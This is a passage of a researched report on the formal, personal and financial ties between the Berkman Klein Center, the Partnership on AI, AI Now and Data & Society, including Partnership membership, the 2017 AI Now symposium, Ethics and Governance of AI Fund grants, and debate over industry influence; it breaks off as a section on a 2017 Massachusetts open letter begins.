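# The Berkman Klein Center and the Partnership on AI, AI Now and Data & Society

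## The four organisations and their formal ties

The Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society (Berkman Klein) is a research centre at Harvard University that studies the internet and digital technology. In the late 2010s it was one of a small group of organisations, most of them American, whose researchers studied how artificial intelligence was affecting courts, workplaces and the news, and who should be responsible for the effects. The group also included the Partnership on AI (the Partnership), a non-profit that large technology companies set up; the AI Now Institute (AI Now), then part of New York University; and Data & Society, an independent research institute in New York. AI Now and Data & Society already belonged to the Partnership when Berkman Klein joined. Berkman Klein was also one of two institutions at the centre of a philanthropic fund that gave money to AI Now and Data &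 Society.

### Who founded them, and what they did

Berkman Klein is the oldest of the four. Charles Nesson, a Harvard law professor, and Jonathan Zittrain founded it at Harvard Law School in the second half of the 1990s. It was called the Berkman Center until 2016. In a short profile on the Partnership on AI's website, *Berkman Klein Center at Harvard University*, the center describes itself as a community of scholars, practitioners, technologists, policy experts and advocates who build tools and teach as well as do research. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2018), its work on AI had three main themes by the summer of 2018: algorithms and justice, media and information quality, and global governance and inclusion.

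The technology researcher danah boyd launched Data & Society in 2014. It is a non-profit that belongs to no university and studies how data-driven technology works in ordinary social settings. When Data & Society announced that it was joining the Partnership, it complained that "utopian dreaming and dystopian anxiety" surrounded AI and offered research on actual social conditions as the remedy.

AI Now was new in 2017. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, both had ties to industry. According to a news item that the institute reposted, Crawford was a professor at New York University and a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research group. The institute's four research areas, according to its profile on the Partnership on AI's *AI Now Institute* page, were rights and liberties, labour and automation, bias and inclusion, and safety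 and critical infrastructure. The institute has operated independently since mid-2022. It now describes itself as a policy research institute and takes no money from corporate donors.

The Partnership differed in that its members included the companies that build AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed it in autumn 2016, and Apple joined early in 2017, as Benjamin Romano reported in Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017). The Partnership still counts Apple among its founders. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff date the formal founding to late 2016 and credit AI researchers from six companies, counting Google and its subsidiary DeepMind as one. They give four goals: to develop and share good practice, to advance public understanding, to provide an open platform for discussion, and to foster socially beneficial uses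 of AI. They also deny that the Partnership is a lobbying organisation, though they intend it to be a resource for policymakers.

The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, later called an Initiative, was a joint project of Berkman Klein and the MIT Media Lab that ran from 2017 to 2022, according to a Knight Foundation evaluation (2022). Its donors built the $27 million Fund around these two anchor institutions and paid them annual grants. AI Now and Data & Society were among the outside organisations that received grants.

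### When each one joined the Partnership

Data & Society was the first of the other three organisations to join the Partnership on AI, in May 2017. It was one of 22 new partners, which eBay's copy of the joint press release, *Partnership on AI Strengthens its Network of Partners and Announce First Initiatives*, divides into eight companies and fourteen non-profits. The companies included Intel, Salesforce and McKinsey, and the non-profits included Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Before then, the Partnership had only three non-profit partners, including OpenAI.

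AI Now joined the Partnership on AI in the autumn of 2017, almost certainly in October, the same year AI Now was founded. The Partnership named it among 21 new partners, joining 32 existing ones, in an undated press release that also introduced the first executive director, Terah Lyons, and announced a meeting in Berlin the following week. Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist who represented the Association for Computing Machinery in the Partnership, dates that meeting, which he calls the kick-off, to October 2017 in *The Partnership on AI* (2018).

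Berkman Klein was the last of the three to join the Partnership on AI, about fifteen months after Data & Society. The Partnership on AI (2018) announced it on 1 August 2018 as one of 18 new members, along with the Wikimedia Foundation, PayPal, the United Nations Development Programme and the MIT Media Lab. The Fund's two anchor institutions, Berkman Klein and the MIT Media Lab, therefore joined on the same day. Neither the Partnership's announcement nor Berkman Klein's mentions a joint decision, though there may have been one. The Partnership's first working groups had started before the two joined, so Berkman Klein had no part, as a partner, in setting them up.

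### What being a partner involved

Organisations apply to join the Partnership on AI, and its board of directors must approve each application. According to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* page, only for-profit partners then make an annual charitable contribution. The *Frequently Asked Questions* also mention membership dues from for-profit partners. Both pages date from after the three bodies joined, but if the same rule applied then, none of the three paid to belong.

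Partners do not get a board seat by joining. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations, initially six of each, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. The directors approve the overall strategy and research framework, and leave the findings of individual projects to others. The Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* describes a later revision that provided for growth to 18 directors over three years and opened the company seats to firms other than the founders, while keeping the balance between companies and non-profits.

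Ordinary partners contributed through working groups. The first three covered safety-critical AI; labour and the economy; and fair, transparent and accountable AI. Together they involved more than 150 people, according to the Partnership on AI's *Working Group Charters*, and each had two co-chairs from partner organisations, one from a company and one from outside industry. The fairness group's co-chairs were Verity Harding of DeepMind and Edward Felten of Princeton. None of the six co-chairs came from AI Now, Data & Society or Berkman Klein.

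Heer belonged to the fairness group and described its work, which was fairly modest. The Partnership on AI's *“Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI” Working Group launches in London* (2018) reports that the group had 70 representatives when it first met, in London in May 2018. By the time it met again at Princeton that August, its members had settled on four projects: introductory papers on fairness, transparency and accountability; case studies; technical challenges; and an effort to bring under-represented communities into technology policy. Membership at this stage meant sending a representative to meetings and helping with drafting.

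Partners were not answerable for what the Partnership on AI published. The clearest case is its April 2019 report on pretrial risk assessment tools, which use statistics to score an arrested person and help a judge decide on release or detention before trial. A California bill that would have required such tools prompted the project. The report set out ten requirements that the tools largely failed to meet, and said that an overwhelming majority of the experts consulted thought the tools were not ready to help decide on detention without an individual hearing. The experts and partners disagreed about whether better tools could ever justify detaining someone in that way, and the report records the disagreement. Between 30 and 40 partners made suggestions or wrote parts of the text, but the report warns that it should not be taken as the view of any specific member.

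That warning follows from the Partnership's general rule, repeated in several of its documents, that it makes its own determinations, to which partners "collectively contribute, but never individually dictate". The rule protects the Partnership from a powerful company and a small non-profit from having to answer for a text it dislikes, but it also makes influence hard to trace, because it hides who argued for what. When VentureBeat asked which organisations had contributed directly to the 2019 report, the Partnership's researcher Alice Xiang declined to name them. The Partnership had more than 80 members at the time, and fewer than half of them contributed to the report. Membership alone therefore doesn't show that Berkman Klein was among the contributors, even though algorithms and justice was one of its own three themes.

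### The reasons they gave

Berkman Klein and Data & Society each published a short statement on joining the Partnership. Both statements quote or paraphrase its goals with approval, but the two organisations offer different things.

Data & Society said it would bring a method. It argued that engagement, together with research "attentive to social dynamics and on-the-ground contexts", could make the discussion of AI clearer and suggest directions for policy, design and technical development. It was open about joining in order to work with industry. It included technical development, which is the companies' business, among those directions, and in its statement it named the founding companies twice and looked forward to collaborating with them on the field's problems.

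Berkman Klein's statement does not name any company. The Center explained the decision by saying that the Partnership's mission "resonates with our own efforts" to study automated technologies and their effect on fairness, human autonomy and justice. Most of the rest of the statement is about the Center's existing programme, which it introduces by mentioning its role as an anchor institution of the Fund. The Center then promises further research on autonomous technologies in government and industry, and on "ways that universities can serve as a countervailing force".

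In this last phrase, Berkman Klein describes universities as a counterweight, though it had just joined a body founded by industry. The two positions are compatible, since an organisation can join a body with companies in order to push back against them, and the Partnership had set aside half its board for people from outside business. But Berkman Klein did not make that argument. It named no working group it meant to join and nothing it hoped to change in the Partnership or its corporate members, so the statement is better evidence of how the center saw its own work in 2018 than of any plan for the membership. The Partnership's press release lists AI Now without giving its reasons for joining.

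### Berkman Klein's record as a partner

Very little is on record about what Berkman Klein then did. The Partnership's announcement of August 2018 promised that new members would take part in the working groups. The center's profile on the Partnership's website contains only its self-description and a link, and names no representative or project. The Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) lists Berkman Klein among the academic partners at the back. The body of the report covers pretrial tools, recommendations on visas for AI researchers, a steering committee on AI and the media, and a project on documenting machine learning systems, but it does not credit Berkman Klein with a part in any of them.

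Heer's 2018 account places a Harvard academic on the Partnership's board. This is weak evidence of a tie to Berkman Klein, because Harvard is a large university and Heer does not connect the seat with the Center.

Berkman Klein was certainly a member of the Partnership, but its activity as a member is undocumented. This doesn't prove that the center was idle, and its people may well have attended meetings or commented on drafts. The annual report is brief and promotional and credits few partners with specific work, and the Partnership withheld the names of contributors to the report on which Berkman Klein had most to offer. These early documents also contain little about Data & Society. The press release of May 2017 mentions "named representatives" of the new partners and introduces several, but nobody from Data & Society.

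### Membership in 2026

AI Now, Berkman Klein and Data & Society are all still partners of the Partnership on AI. *PAI annual report 2025* (2026), published in March, lists all three, along with the MIT Media Lab. AI Now also appears in the January 2020 list and on the partner pages that the Partnership on AI posted in July 2021, and there is no sign that it ever left.

Names do disappear from the Partnership on AI's partner lists, which is some evidence that old ones aren't kept out of habit. Human Rights Watch, which joined alongside Data & Society in 2017, was gone by January 2020. Access Now, a digital rights group that announced its resignation in a public letter, was on the January 2020 list but is not on the current one. Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation are also absent from the current list. Since partners could leave and staff updated the list when they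 did, staying on it for eight or nine years reflects at least a decision not to leave.

AI Now today refuses corporate donations and describes its task as holding the technology industry to account, while the Partnership drew 53 per cent of its revenue from companies, according to the same annual report. AI Now can keep to its policy and remain a partner because non-profit partners neither pay the Partnership nor endorse what it publishes. The lists and announcements establish that a formal tie exists and roughly when it began. They do not show whether AI Now agrees with the Partnership, or whether anyone from Berkman Klein has influenced the Partnership's work.

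## Shared events, projects and people

The Berkman Klein Center kept a public list of organisations connected to its AI work, which it described as "some of the supporters, collaborators, and friends in our work". The list includes AI Now, Data & Society, the Partnership on AI and sixteen others, among them Mozilla, the World Economic Forum, the United Nations telecommunications agency and Harvard's computer science department. The center did not identify which were supporters, collaborators or friends, so being listed is weak evidence that an organisation had worked with it.

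The individual entries are more useful. AI Now's entry covers its research areas, its symposiums of 2016, 2017 and 2018, and a report by Crawford, Whittaker and two co-authors on how public agencies should assess the algorithms they use. The Data & Society entry covers a policy project on robots and automation, a paper that sorts the social problems practitioners had described in interviews, and a project on how algorithms affect public debate. The Partnership's entry is one sentence about its purposes. The three organisations did all this work separately from Berkman Klein. Oddly, Berkman Klein's staff didn't mention on the page that the center belonged to the Partnership. They described AI Now's October 2018 symposium as recent, so the center had been a member for at least two months when they last updated the page.

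Other entries on the list do include shared work. The MIT Media Lab's entry has a paper on risk assessment in criminal justice that Jonathan Zittrain wrote with Joi Ito, the lab's director, and three others. Another entry records a conference in Rio de Janeiro that Berkman Klein's international network of research centres co-hosted. The list has nothing similar for AI Now, Data & Society or the Partnership, which is modest evidence that there was little joint work to report by late 2018.

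The Berkman Klein Center first published the list as a set of "related resources", which it described as a sample of work that others in the field were already doing, and later relabelled it. This helps to explain why the three organisations are on it. The earlier version mentions the Fund's launch in January 2017 but only the first of AI Now's symposiums, so it probably dates from the first half of 2017. It already included all three organisations, and much of the wording about Data & Society and the Partnership is the same in both versions.

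### The AI Now symposium of July 2017

The best-documented shared event is AI Now's second annual symposium, held at the MIT Media Lab on 10 July 2017. The first was held a year earlier with the Obama White House as a partner, and Data & Society's people were close to it. Data & Society's *Artificial Intelligence Now* (2016), a message dated 6 July 2016, offered "crew" tickets to the sold-out public session and promised panels with many members of Data & Society's network. Data & Society and AI Now's founders therefore knew each other before either the Fund or the Partnership existed.

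In the Fund's launch statement of January 2017, Omidyar Network (2017), one of the donors, named the second symposium as an example of the existing efforts the Fund would collaborate with. The AI Now Institute's *2017 Symposium* page lists AI Now as host and the Fund, the MacArthur Foundation and the Media Lab as supporters.

The day had two parts, a closed workshop for experts and a free public session in the evening. The 2022 evaluation of the Fund, by Etulain, Barry and Horváth, takes its attendance figures from AI Now's own report to its funders. The workshop drew 103 people and the public session 299, with another 390 on a waiting list. Another 2,310 people watched the livestream, and Google offices in the United States and Britain hosted three viewing parties. The evaluation does not explain the choice of Google, but the most likely reason is that Whittaker still worked there.

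Briana Vecchione, then a civic technology fellow at Microsoft in New York, described the day in *AINow Symposium Recap* (Vecchione, 2017). She reports that the organisers asked each guest to come ready to name the issue this community most needed to address within the next twelve months. Participants gave short talks on bias, labour, rights and governance, and the conversation soon turned to the uneven distribution of power in the design of AI systems. People discussed how to define malpractice, how to measure and sample data properly, and how to correct for historical injustice. The statements that Vecchione recorded from the closing discussion are mostly open questions and general appeals, such as how to "democratize the AI space", and do not amount to a joint programme that the participants' employers could have signed.

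The evening panels covered bias in AI systems, rights and liberties, and what the advance notice called "Governance Gaps Under Trump" (Wright, 2017, *AI Now Initiative Symposium on July 10th, 2017*). Crawford and Whittaker opened the session with examples from the previous year (2017, *AI Now 2017 Symposium*). One was a RAND study, which found that predictive policing in Chicago had not reduced violent crime but had increased the harassment and arrest of people on the police's "heat list". Another was a Texas ruling that teachers had a right to challenge performance rankings produced by an algorithm. They also complained that the White House science office, their partner in 2016, had stopped working actively on AI policy. They ended by announcing AI Now as a research institute in New York, with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) as its first partner.

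Berkman Klein's documented role in the symposium is indirect. It was an anchor institution of the Fund that helped to pay for the event, and the donors' plan of January 2017 gave it a place on the board that would distribute awards. Neither AI Now's page nor Vecchione's account lists the center as an organiser or anyone from it as a speaker. Some of its people may well have been among the 103 experts, since the Media Lab is in the same city. The Berkman Klein Center dates the Fund's announcement of $7.6 million in commitments to 10 July 2017, the day of the symposium. The Fund may have timed the announcement to coincide with the event, but that would link AI Now to the Fund more than to the center's researchers.

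Etulain and colleagues count the symposium among the large events "convened under the Initiative". That is natural for a funder's evaluators, but it doesn't distinguish paying for a meeting from running it. The Media Lab did more for the symposium than Berkman Klein, because it provided the building as well as being an anchor of the Fund.

### Who wrote the report

The symposium contributed to the *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017), which reviewed the year's research and made ten recommendations. The first was that public agencies in areas such as criminal justice, health care and welfare should stop using "black box" systems. The report's title page is better evidence of joint work than the symposium's guest list, and it lists all four authors at New York University. Crawford and Whittaker also listed jobs at founding companies of the Partnership, which they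 held while running AI Now.

Andrew Selbst, one of the report's two editors, held posts at Yale's Information Society Project and Data & Society at the same time. The other editor, Solon Barocas, was at Cornell. Through Selbst, someone from Data & Society contributed to an AI Now publication, though that doesn't make Data & Society a co-publisher. No author or editor listed Berkman Klein as an affiliation, even though criminal justice was one of the center's areas of work that year.

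Campolo and colleagues thank the experts at the symposium for informing the recommendations, but present the recommendations as the views of AI Now. Attending the day's workshop therefore did not count as endorsement of the text by participants or their employers.

### The events that Berkman Klein did host

Berkman Klein also organised meetings on AI with other partners in the same period. The largest was the Global Symposium on AI and Inclusion, held in Rio de Janeiro in November 2017. According to Etulain and colleagues, the center hosted it with the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio, on behalf of an international network of internet research centres. More than 170 people from over 40 countries attended the three-day event. According to the center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2016–2017*, it had also worked with the Digital Asia Hub and several universities that year on meetings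 in Hong Kong, South Korea and Japan.

The Berkman Klein Center's closest partner was the MIT Media Lab. The two held a meeting called AI Advance, which the center intended as a "community kickoff" for their joint work under the Fund. They also ran a fellowship programme called Assembly. Berkman Klein organised the 2017 pilot on digital security, in which sixteen developers and technology professionals took a three-week course at Harvard and then spent twelve weeks building projects in teams. In 2018 the subject changed to AI, and the Media Lab became co-host.

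Assembly deliberately drew on industry. Berkman Klein Center's *2017 Assembly Fellowship* lists a software engineer at Cisco in the first group. Assembly also drew on people already around Harvard. By 2019, Sarah Newman, a member of the 2018 cohort, was a Berkman Klein fellow and a senior researcher at metaLAB, a Harvard arts and technology group. According to her biography for RightsCon, a digital rights conference, she also co-founded the Data Nutrition Project, whose members examine the datasets used to build AI systems.

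### People with more than one affiliation

Assembly also produced the clearest career link between Berkman Klein and Data & Society. Ania Calderon worked on open data for the Mexican government from 2012 to 2016, as a general director for its National Digital Strategy. She then led the Open Data Charter, which works with governments to publish data. She was twice a fellow in Assembly's programme on AI, where she co-founded the project AI Blindspot. Data & Society (2021) appointed her managing director in July 2021, and Data & Society (2025) still listed her as managing director, for strategy and engagement, in October 2025.

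Calderon held these posts in succession. Assembly did not take up AI until 2018, so her fellowships must fall between that year and her appointment. When Data & Society announced the appointment, its executive director, Janet Haven, praised her experience in government and civil society. The fellowships appeared only in the closing paragraph, with her degree and board memberships. They may have helped her get the job, but Haven did not present them as the reason. The Media Lab co-hosted Assembly from 2018, so the connection is partly MIT's.

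Mary Gray was a senior researcher at Microsoft when she gave a talk on online piecework at the Berkman Center, recorded in MediaBerkman's *Mary L. Gray on Re-assembling the Assembly Line* (2015). On 8 May 2019 she spoke at Data & Society about *Ghost Work*, her book with the computer scientist Siddharth Suri. In the transcript of that talk, *Databite No. 119*, the institute's director of research introduces her as both a senior researcher at Microsoft Research and a fellow of Berkman Klein.

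Gray's case therefore has some connection to three of the organisations, since Microsoft was a founder of the Partnership. Data & Society's *Ghost Work* (2019) describes the book as being about the hidden workforce that keeps the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Uber running. Gray thus criticised her employer's industry in public despite her double affiliation. The talk was an invited one, and her affiliations do not make it a joint project.

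A looser tie appears in Data & Society's *Past Advisors and Affiliates*, which includes only one former affiliate from Berkman Klein over the institute's whole history. Data & Society's affiliates are outsiders nominated by a staff member. The institute encourages them to attend its events, and some have written reports or policy briefs for it.

Berkman Klein and the Media Lab shared more people, including more senior ones. Ethan Zuckerman, who directed the lab's Center for Civic Media, had earlier worked with the Berkman Center on civic media and freedom of speech online. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Defiance Speaker Bios*, Ito was head of the lab when he began a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School, which he held from July 2017 to June 2020.

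A Harvard affiliation does not by itself establish a link with Berkman Klein. Joan Donovan, for example, briefed members of Congress on manipulated media under a grant from the Fund, but she did so from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, a separate body.

### Why shared careers are weak evidence of coordination

A Berkman Klein fellow can hold a full-time job elsewhere, as Gray did, and the center has many fellows. Its 2016–17 annual report described a growing group of scholars, designers, lawyers, entrepreneurs and activists. The field was small enough for AI Now to gather about a hundred of its leading experts in one room, so some people would have had posts at two or three of these organisations even without any coordination between them.

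Fellows also act independently. Jenny Korn, for example, founded and coordinated a working group on race and media while a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center. Fellows' activities at another institute are not the center's policy.

It also matters whether someone held the posts in succession or at the same time. Someone who has moved, as Calderon did, brings contacts and habits of work but no longer answers to the old employer, while a person holding both posts could pass information between them or feel a conflict of loyalty. A biography can't show that either kind of link affected the organisations. That would take evidence of a decision that came out differently because of the link, such as a shared budget or a change in a policy position.

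Tim Hwang's position was different because it included coordination. The Fund's steering committee, formed in October 2017, hired Hwang as director to oversee all the grants and to choose projects with Berkman Klein and the Media Lab. This coordination is documented, but it concerned which projects to fund.

The two anchor institutions said openly that they were building a global network of scholars and advocates with the Fund's support, which is enough to explain the contacts among grantees. People interviewed by Etulain and colleagues disagreed about how far this had worked. Some thought that an AI ethics community definitely existed and that Berkman Klein and MIT had contributed to it, while others thought that computer scientists and social scientists had never really come together. The evaluators advised future funders to consider internal newsletters, discussion forums or annual meetings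 for their grantees, which suggests that the grantees had not been working closely together.

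## Grant records: how the money was shared

Five donors announced the Fund in January 2017 with pledges of $27 million. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, the arts and American cities, committed $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the Raptor Group, added $1 million each.

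In their 2022 evaluation of the Fund, Etulain and colleagues count only $26 million. They credit the Omidyar share to Luminate, another of the Omidyars' philanthropies, and don't list Pallotta as a donor. Pallotta's $1 million pledge equals the shortfall, but the evaluators don't explain the omission.

The first grants followed in July 2017 and totalled $7.6 million. The anchor institutions, Berkman Klein and the Media Lab, received $5.9 million for work on the media, criminal justice and self-driving vehicles. Seven other organisations shared $1.7 million, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. AI Now was to study the use of AI in critical infrastructure, looking at bias, data collection and health care. Data & Society planned to observe closely AI systems that depend on human labour, to find out how and why that labour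 is so often hidden.

The other five were Access Now, the Digital Asia Hub in Hong Kong, the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio, a Cambridge University centre on the future of intelligence, and FAT ML, a research conference on fairness in machine learning. Berkman Klein had incubated the Digital Asia Hub and was about to host a symposium with the Rio institute, so at least two of the seven already worked with it.

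### Three routes to a grant

The Fund's organisers wanted to make decisions quickly and with little formality, an approach Etulain and colleagues call a "Silicon Valley mindset". Most of the money went to the anchor institutions as annual grants, for three years to Berkman Klein and two to the Media Lab. These five grants totalled $14,482,436, an average of nearly $2.9 million each.

Most of the rest consisted of 29 network grants, which totaled $8,093,448 and averaged about $280,000. Hwang and the two anchor institutions found the recipients through their own contacts. The Berkman Klein Center had said at the launch that it was not planning an open call, though it invited other researchers to get in touch.

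The Fund held one open competition, in 2019, on AI and the news. Seven winners shared $750,000. The Fund gave out the rest of its money, about 97 per cent, without open competition. Hwang described the competition grants as smaller and more experimental than the others, and less likely to go to established organisations.

AI Now and Data & Society both received network grants. The Fund announced their first grants three months before it had a steering committee, which eventually had 18 members, six of whom could vote. The donors had planned a seat for Berkman Klein on the board that awarded grants, so the center was probably in a position to influence both first grants. The July announcement does not name who proposed or approved them, so the center's part in the decisions is unknown.

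### The final accounts

The money from the three routes totals $23,325,884. Etulain and colleagues give an amount for each recipient, and dividing that amount by the total gives the recipient's share.

| Recipient | Amount | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein | $8,314,773 | 35.6% |
| MIT Media Lab | $6,167,663 | 26.4% |
| Five other grants to Harvard units | $1,295,685 | 5.6% |
| AI Now | $662,000 | 2.8% |
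| Data & Society | $200,000 | 0.9% |
| All other recipients | $6,685,763 | 28.7% |

Berkman Klein received more than twelve times as much from the Fund as AI Now and more than forty times as much as Data & Society. The grants were important even to a well-endowed center. Berkman Klein says the 2016 gift from Michael Klein that gave the center its present name was $15 million, and the Fund's three years of grants came to more than half of that.

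The five other Harvard grants went to the Shorenstein Center ($700,000), a law school programme on armed conflict ($280,685), the engineering school ($135,000), an ethics centre ($120,000) and an accelerator for projects from the Assembly fellowship ($60,000). They bring Harvard's total to $9,610,458, about 41 per cent of the Fund. Only the accelerator was closely tied to Berkman Klein, so Harvard's total overstates the center's own share.

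AI Now's 2.8 per cent was far smaller than the anchors' shares, but it was one of the largest awards to any other recipient. Only The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, and the Shorenstein Center clearly received more. Data & Society's $200,000 was below the average network grant. These percentages are shares of the Fund, so they don't show how large each grant was relative to the recipient's budget. The $662,000 that AI Now received may have mattered more to a new institute than several times that sum would have to an old one.

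Etulain and colleagues list $400,000 each for Hwang and the University of Texas at Austin, for an online event in 2021 on investigating disinformation. Counting both sums would put the entries about $340,000 over the Fund's stated total, so the two probably shared a single grant. Either way, Hwang, who had directed the Fund, also received money from it. The entries do not record who approved the grant, but in a fund that worked through personal contacts, the people choosing projects and the people running them could be closely connected.

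### Money between the Fund, Data & Society and the Partnership

The work the Fund supported at Data & Society included advising the Partnership and taking part in its working groups, which is the clearest financial link between the Fund and the Partnership. Donors who had built their project around two universities were also supporting an independent institute's work inside a body founded by industry. The grant records also show that Data & Society was active as a partner, which the Partnership's early announcements do not show.

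The Partnership, which charges non-profits nothing for membership, also gave money to Data & Society. Data & Society's public list of funders, which covers donations of more than $10,000, includes the Partnership for 2018 but doesn't give the amount or purpose. Berkman Klein's grant entry mentions advice to governments, United Nations bodies and Facebook, but no work with the Partnership.

### Concentration in universities

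Universities and their institutes made up fewer than half of the Fund's 39 grantees but received 80 per cent of its money. The two anchor institutions alone received 62 per cent of the total. The other academic grantees, apparently including AI Now, which was then part of New York University, shared about 18 per cent. Advocacy groups received 5 per cent, as did think tanks and independent research organisations such as Data & Society. Six of the 39 grantees were outside the United States.

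Etulain and colleagues concluded that the Fund could have done more for diversity, given its international ambitions. They suggested that future funders survey a field before choosing recipients, and perhaps cap the number of grants to any one type of organisation. Such a cap would have had little effect on the anchors, which held only five awards between them, while a cap on the amount of money would have had a much larger effect.

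One of the two main arguments for the anchor model was speed. Martin Tisné of Luminate recalled that in 2016 the study of AI ethics was moving fast and "hadn't taken shape at all". Berkman Klein and the Media Lab already had staff, fellows and projects to build on, and the Fund could pay them while it looked for other recipients.

The other argument was that universities could be a counterweight to industry. The Fund's founders wrote that two academic anchors would bring together voices "that might not be possible with industry-driven or other efforts". Constellation Research's *MIT, Harvard, Tech Industry Luminaries Team Up on Fund for Ethical AI* quotes this passage just after mentioning the Partnership. Zittrain told the evaluators that advances in AI would come from whoever had the data or the most PhDs, and that large companies were supporting more PhDs than universities. Etulain and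 colleagues thought this case for the Fund might still hold in 2022, although donors could never match what companies spend.

Speed is a good reason for network grants, which reached AI Now in the year it was founded. It is a weaker reason for funding Berkman Klein for a third year, because by then many others were working in the field. The organisers of FAT ML had planned to keep an annotated bibliography of research on the subject, but found within the first year of their grant that there was too much to keep up with. The counterweight argument supports funding people outside companies, but it applies to AI Now or the Electronic Frontier Foundation as much as to Harvard. The Fund was also less separate from the industry than the argument implies, because its two largest donations came from fortunes made in technology. Whether such funding ended up serving the industry is a separate dispute.

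### How far to trust the evaluation

The Miami Foundation, which managed the Fund's money, commissioned the evaluation with the donors in August 2021. The evaluators read more than 200 documents and interviewed 30 people, of whom 25 were grantees, three were from Berkman Klein and the Media Lab, and only two were from outside organisations. They also surveyed 37 grantees, of whom eight replied.

The grant figures are the most reliable findings because the evaluators had financial documents to work from. The claims about influence are weaker. A quarter of the grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. AI Now, for instance, reported that the Canadian government had proposed to require an impact assessment for every automated decision system. Berkman Klein and the Media Lab reported that Massachusetts legislators had changed a bill on pretrial risk assessment tools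 after the two sent a letter about it. Both accounts may well be true, but they came from the grantees, and the Fund had set no measures of success at the start to check them against.

The criticisms deserve more weight, because neither the donors nor the grantees had much reason to invent them. Under its first grant agreement, of September 2017, Berkman Klein was to work with the Media Lab to create a "common roof" for people from universities, civil society and industry. Etulain and colleagues found that some grantees had met at one another's meetings, but that no official effort had been made to bring the funded projects together. Even Berkman Klein and the Media Lab did not sustain their collaboration. No one had properly defined the community that the Fund was supposed to build, so the evaluators thought it nearly impossible to judge whether that community had grown or become stronger.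 A grant from the same fund is therefore poor evidence that AI Now or Data & Society worked with Berkman Klein.

### Money from companies

Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) says that the institute was founded in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft and that Microsoft made its final grant in 2017. The institute joined the Partnership and won its grant from the Fund that same year. Its founder, danah boyd, has worked at Microsoft Research since 2009 and was still there when the statement appeared, six years after Microsoft's final grant.

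Since January 2020, Data & Society has vetted each potential donor under a written policy. It refuses money from donors whose conduct clearly conflicts with its values or who might appear to influence its work. The policy allows company money, and the 2024 funders include a technology ethics lab that IBM runs with the University of Notre Dame.

AI Now's policy is stricter, because it refuses all corporate donors. But its earlier funders included Microsoft Research and DeepMind, according to InfluenceWatch, a website on non-profit funding run by a conservative research group. AI Now's two founders worked at Microsoft and Google, which owns DeepMind. The institute says its foundation grants generally support its broad goals rather than particular projects.

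Berkman Klein Center's *Past Support* lists many corporate donors, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM, four of the six companies that founded the Partnership, as well as AT&T, eBay and PayPal. The list has no dates or amounts, so it does not show whether these companies were funding the center when it began its work on AI. The center says in its *Funding & Support Policies*, last updated in December 2024, that corporate gifts never made up more than 10 per cent of its annual budget and that it had no corporate funding at that time. It takes company money only as gifts, with no promised results. It has also received shares of class-action settlements, including one with Facebook, but in those cases a court chose the recipient.

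The Partnership depends on companies far more. Its six founding companies first supported it with multi-year grants, according to the Partnership on AI, and companies still provided 53 per cent of its revenue in 2025. It accepts their main contributions only as general support, so that no company can pay for a particular project. This rule makes it harder to buy a specific finding, but it does less to reduce the risk that the Partnership will avoid offending donors whose money it needs next year. That risk is greater than it would be if companies provided 10 per cent or less of its revenue.

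### The same donors in 2025 and 2026

Several of the Fund's donors still support these organisations. Data & Society lists grants from the Knight Foundation for 2024 to 2029, from Omidyar Network for 2024 to 2026 and from the Hewlett Foundation for 2023 to 2026. It also lists the Fund itself as a funder in 2024, two years after the evaluators say the Fund's work ended. Leftover money could explain this, since the grants Etulain and colleagues counted came to about $2.7 million less than the Fund raised, but the list gives no details.

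Omidyar Network, unlike Knight and Hewlett, is also a founding partner of Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations that plans to direct more than $500 million over five years to making AI serve the public. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, in May 2026 the coalition gave $500,000 each to AI Now and the Partnership, and $3 million to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society to give communities a say in how AI is built and used. The AI Civics grant is fifteen times what Data & Society received from the Fund, but the project has at least one other partner, the Digital Public Library of America. Because the foundations pool their money for these grants, it isn't possible to trace Omidyar Network's contribution to any one recipient.

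The MacArthur Foundation, another founding partner, announced separate grants in February 2026, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $500,000 for Data & Society. Together with the coalition's grant, the $2 million brings AI Now's new funding to $2.5 million, almost four times its total from the Fund. MacArthur did not donate to the Fund, though it helped pay for AI Now's 2017 symposium.

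Neither foundation named Berkman Klein among the recipients, but MacArthur gave it a separate grant for general running costs that lasts until December 2026. At the end of 2024, its supporters also included two of the Fund's original donors. Knight was paying for a fellowship programme on technology governance, and Hoffman for digital teaching tools and an institute on social media.

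## Testimony and criticism: the dispute over industry influence

By 2019 critics were arguing that technology companies had too much influence over research on AI ethics, and that bodies such as the Partnership helped these companies avoid regulation. The most specific evidence comes from a disagreement about pretrial risk assessment tools, in which people from Berkman Klein, the Media Lab, AI Now and the Partnership all took positions.

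### Advice to Massachusetts

On 27 October 2017 the Massachusetts Senate passed a bill requiring the state to create or choose such a tool. Two weeks later eleven researchers from Harvard and MIT, including Zittrain and Ito, asked legislators to study the matter first. They wrote *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017) as individuals, but most of them worked on the joint AI programme of Berkman Klein and the Media Lab.

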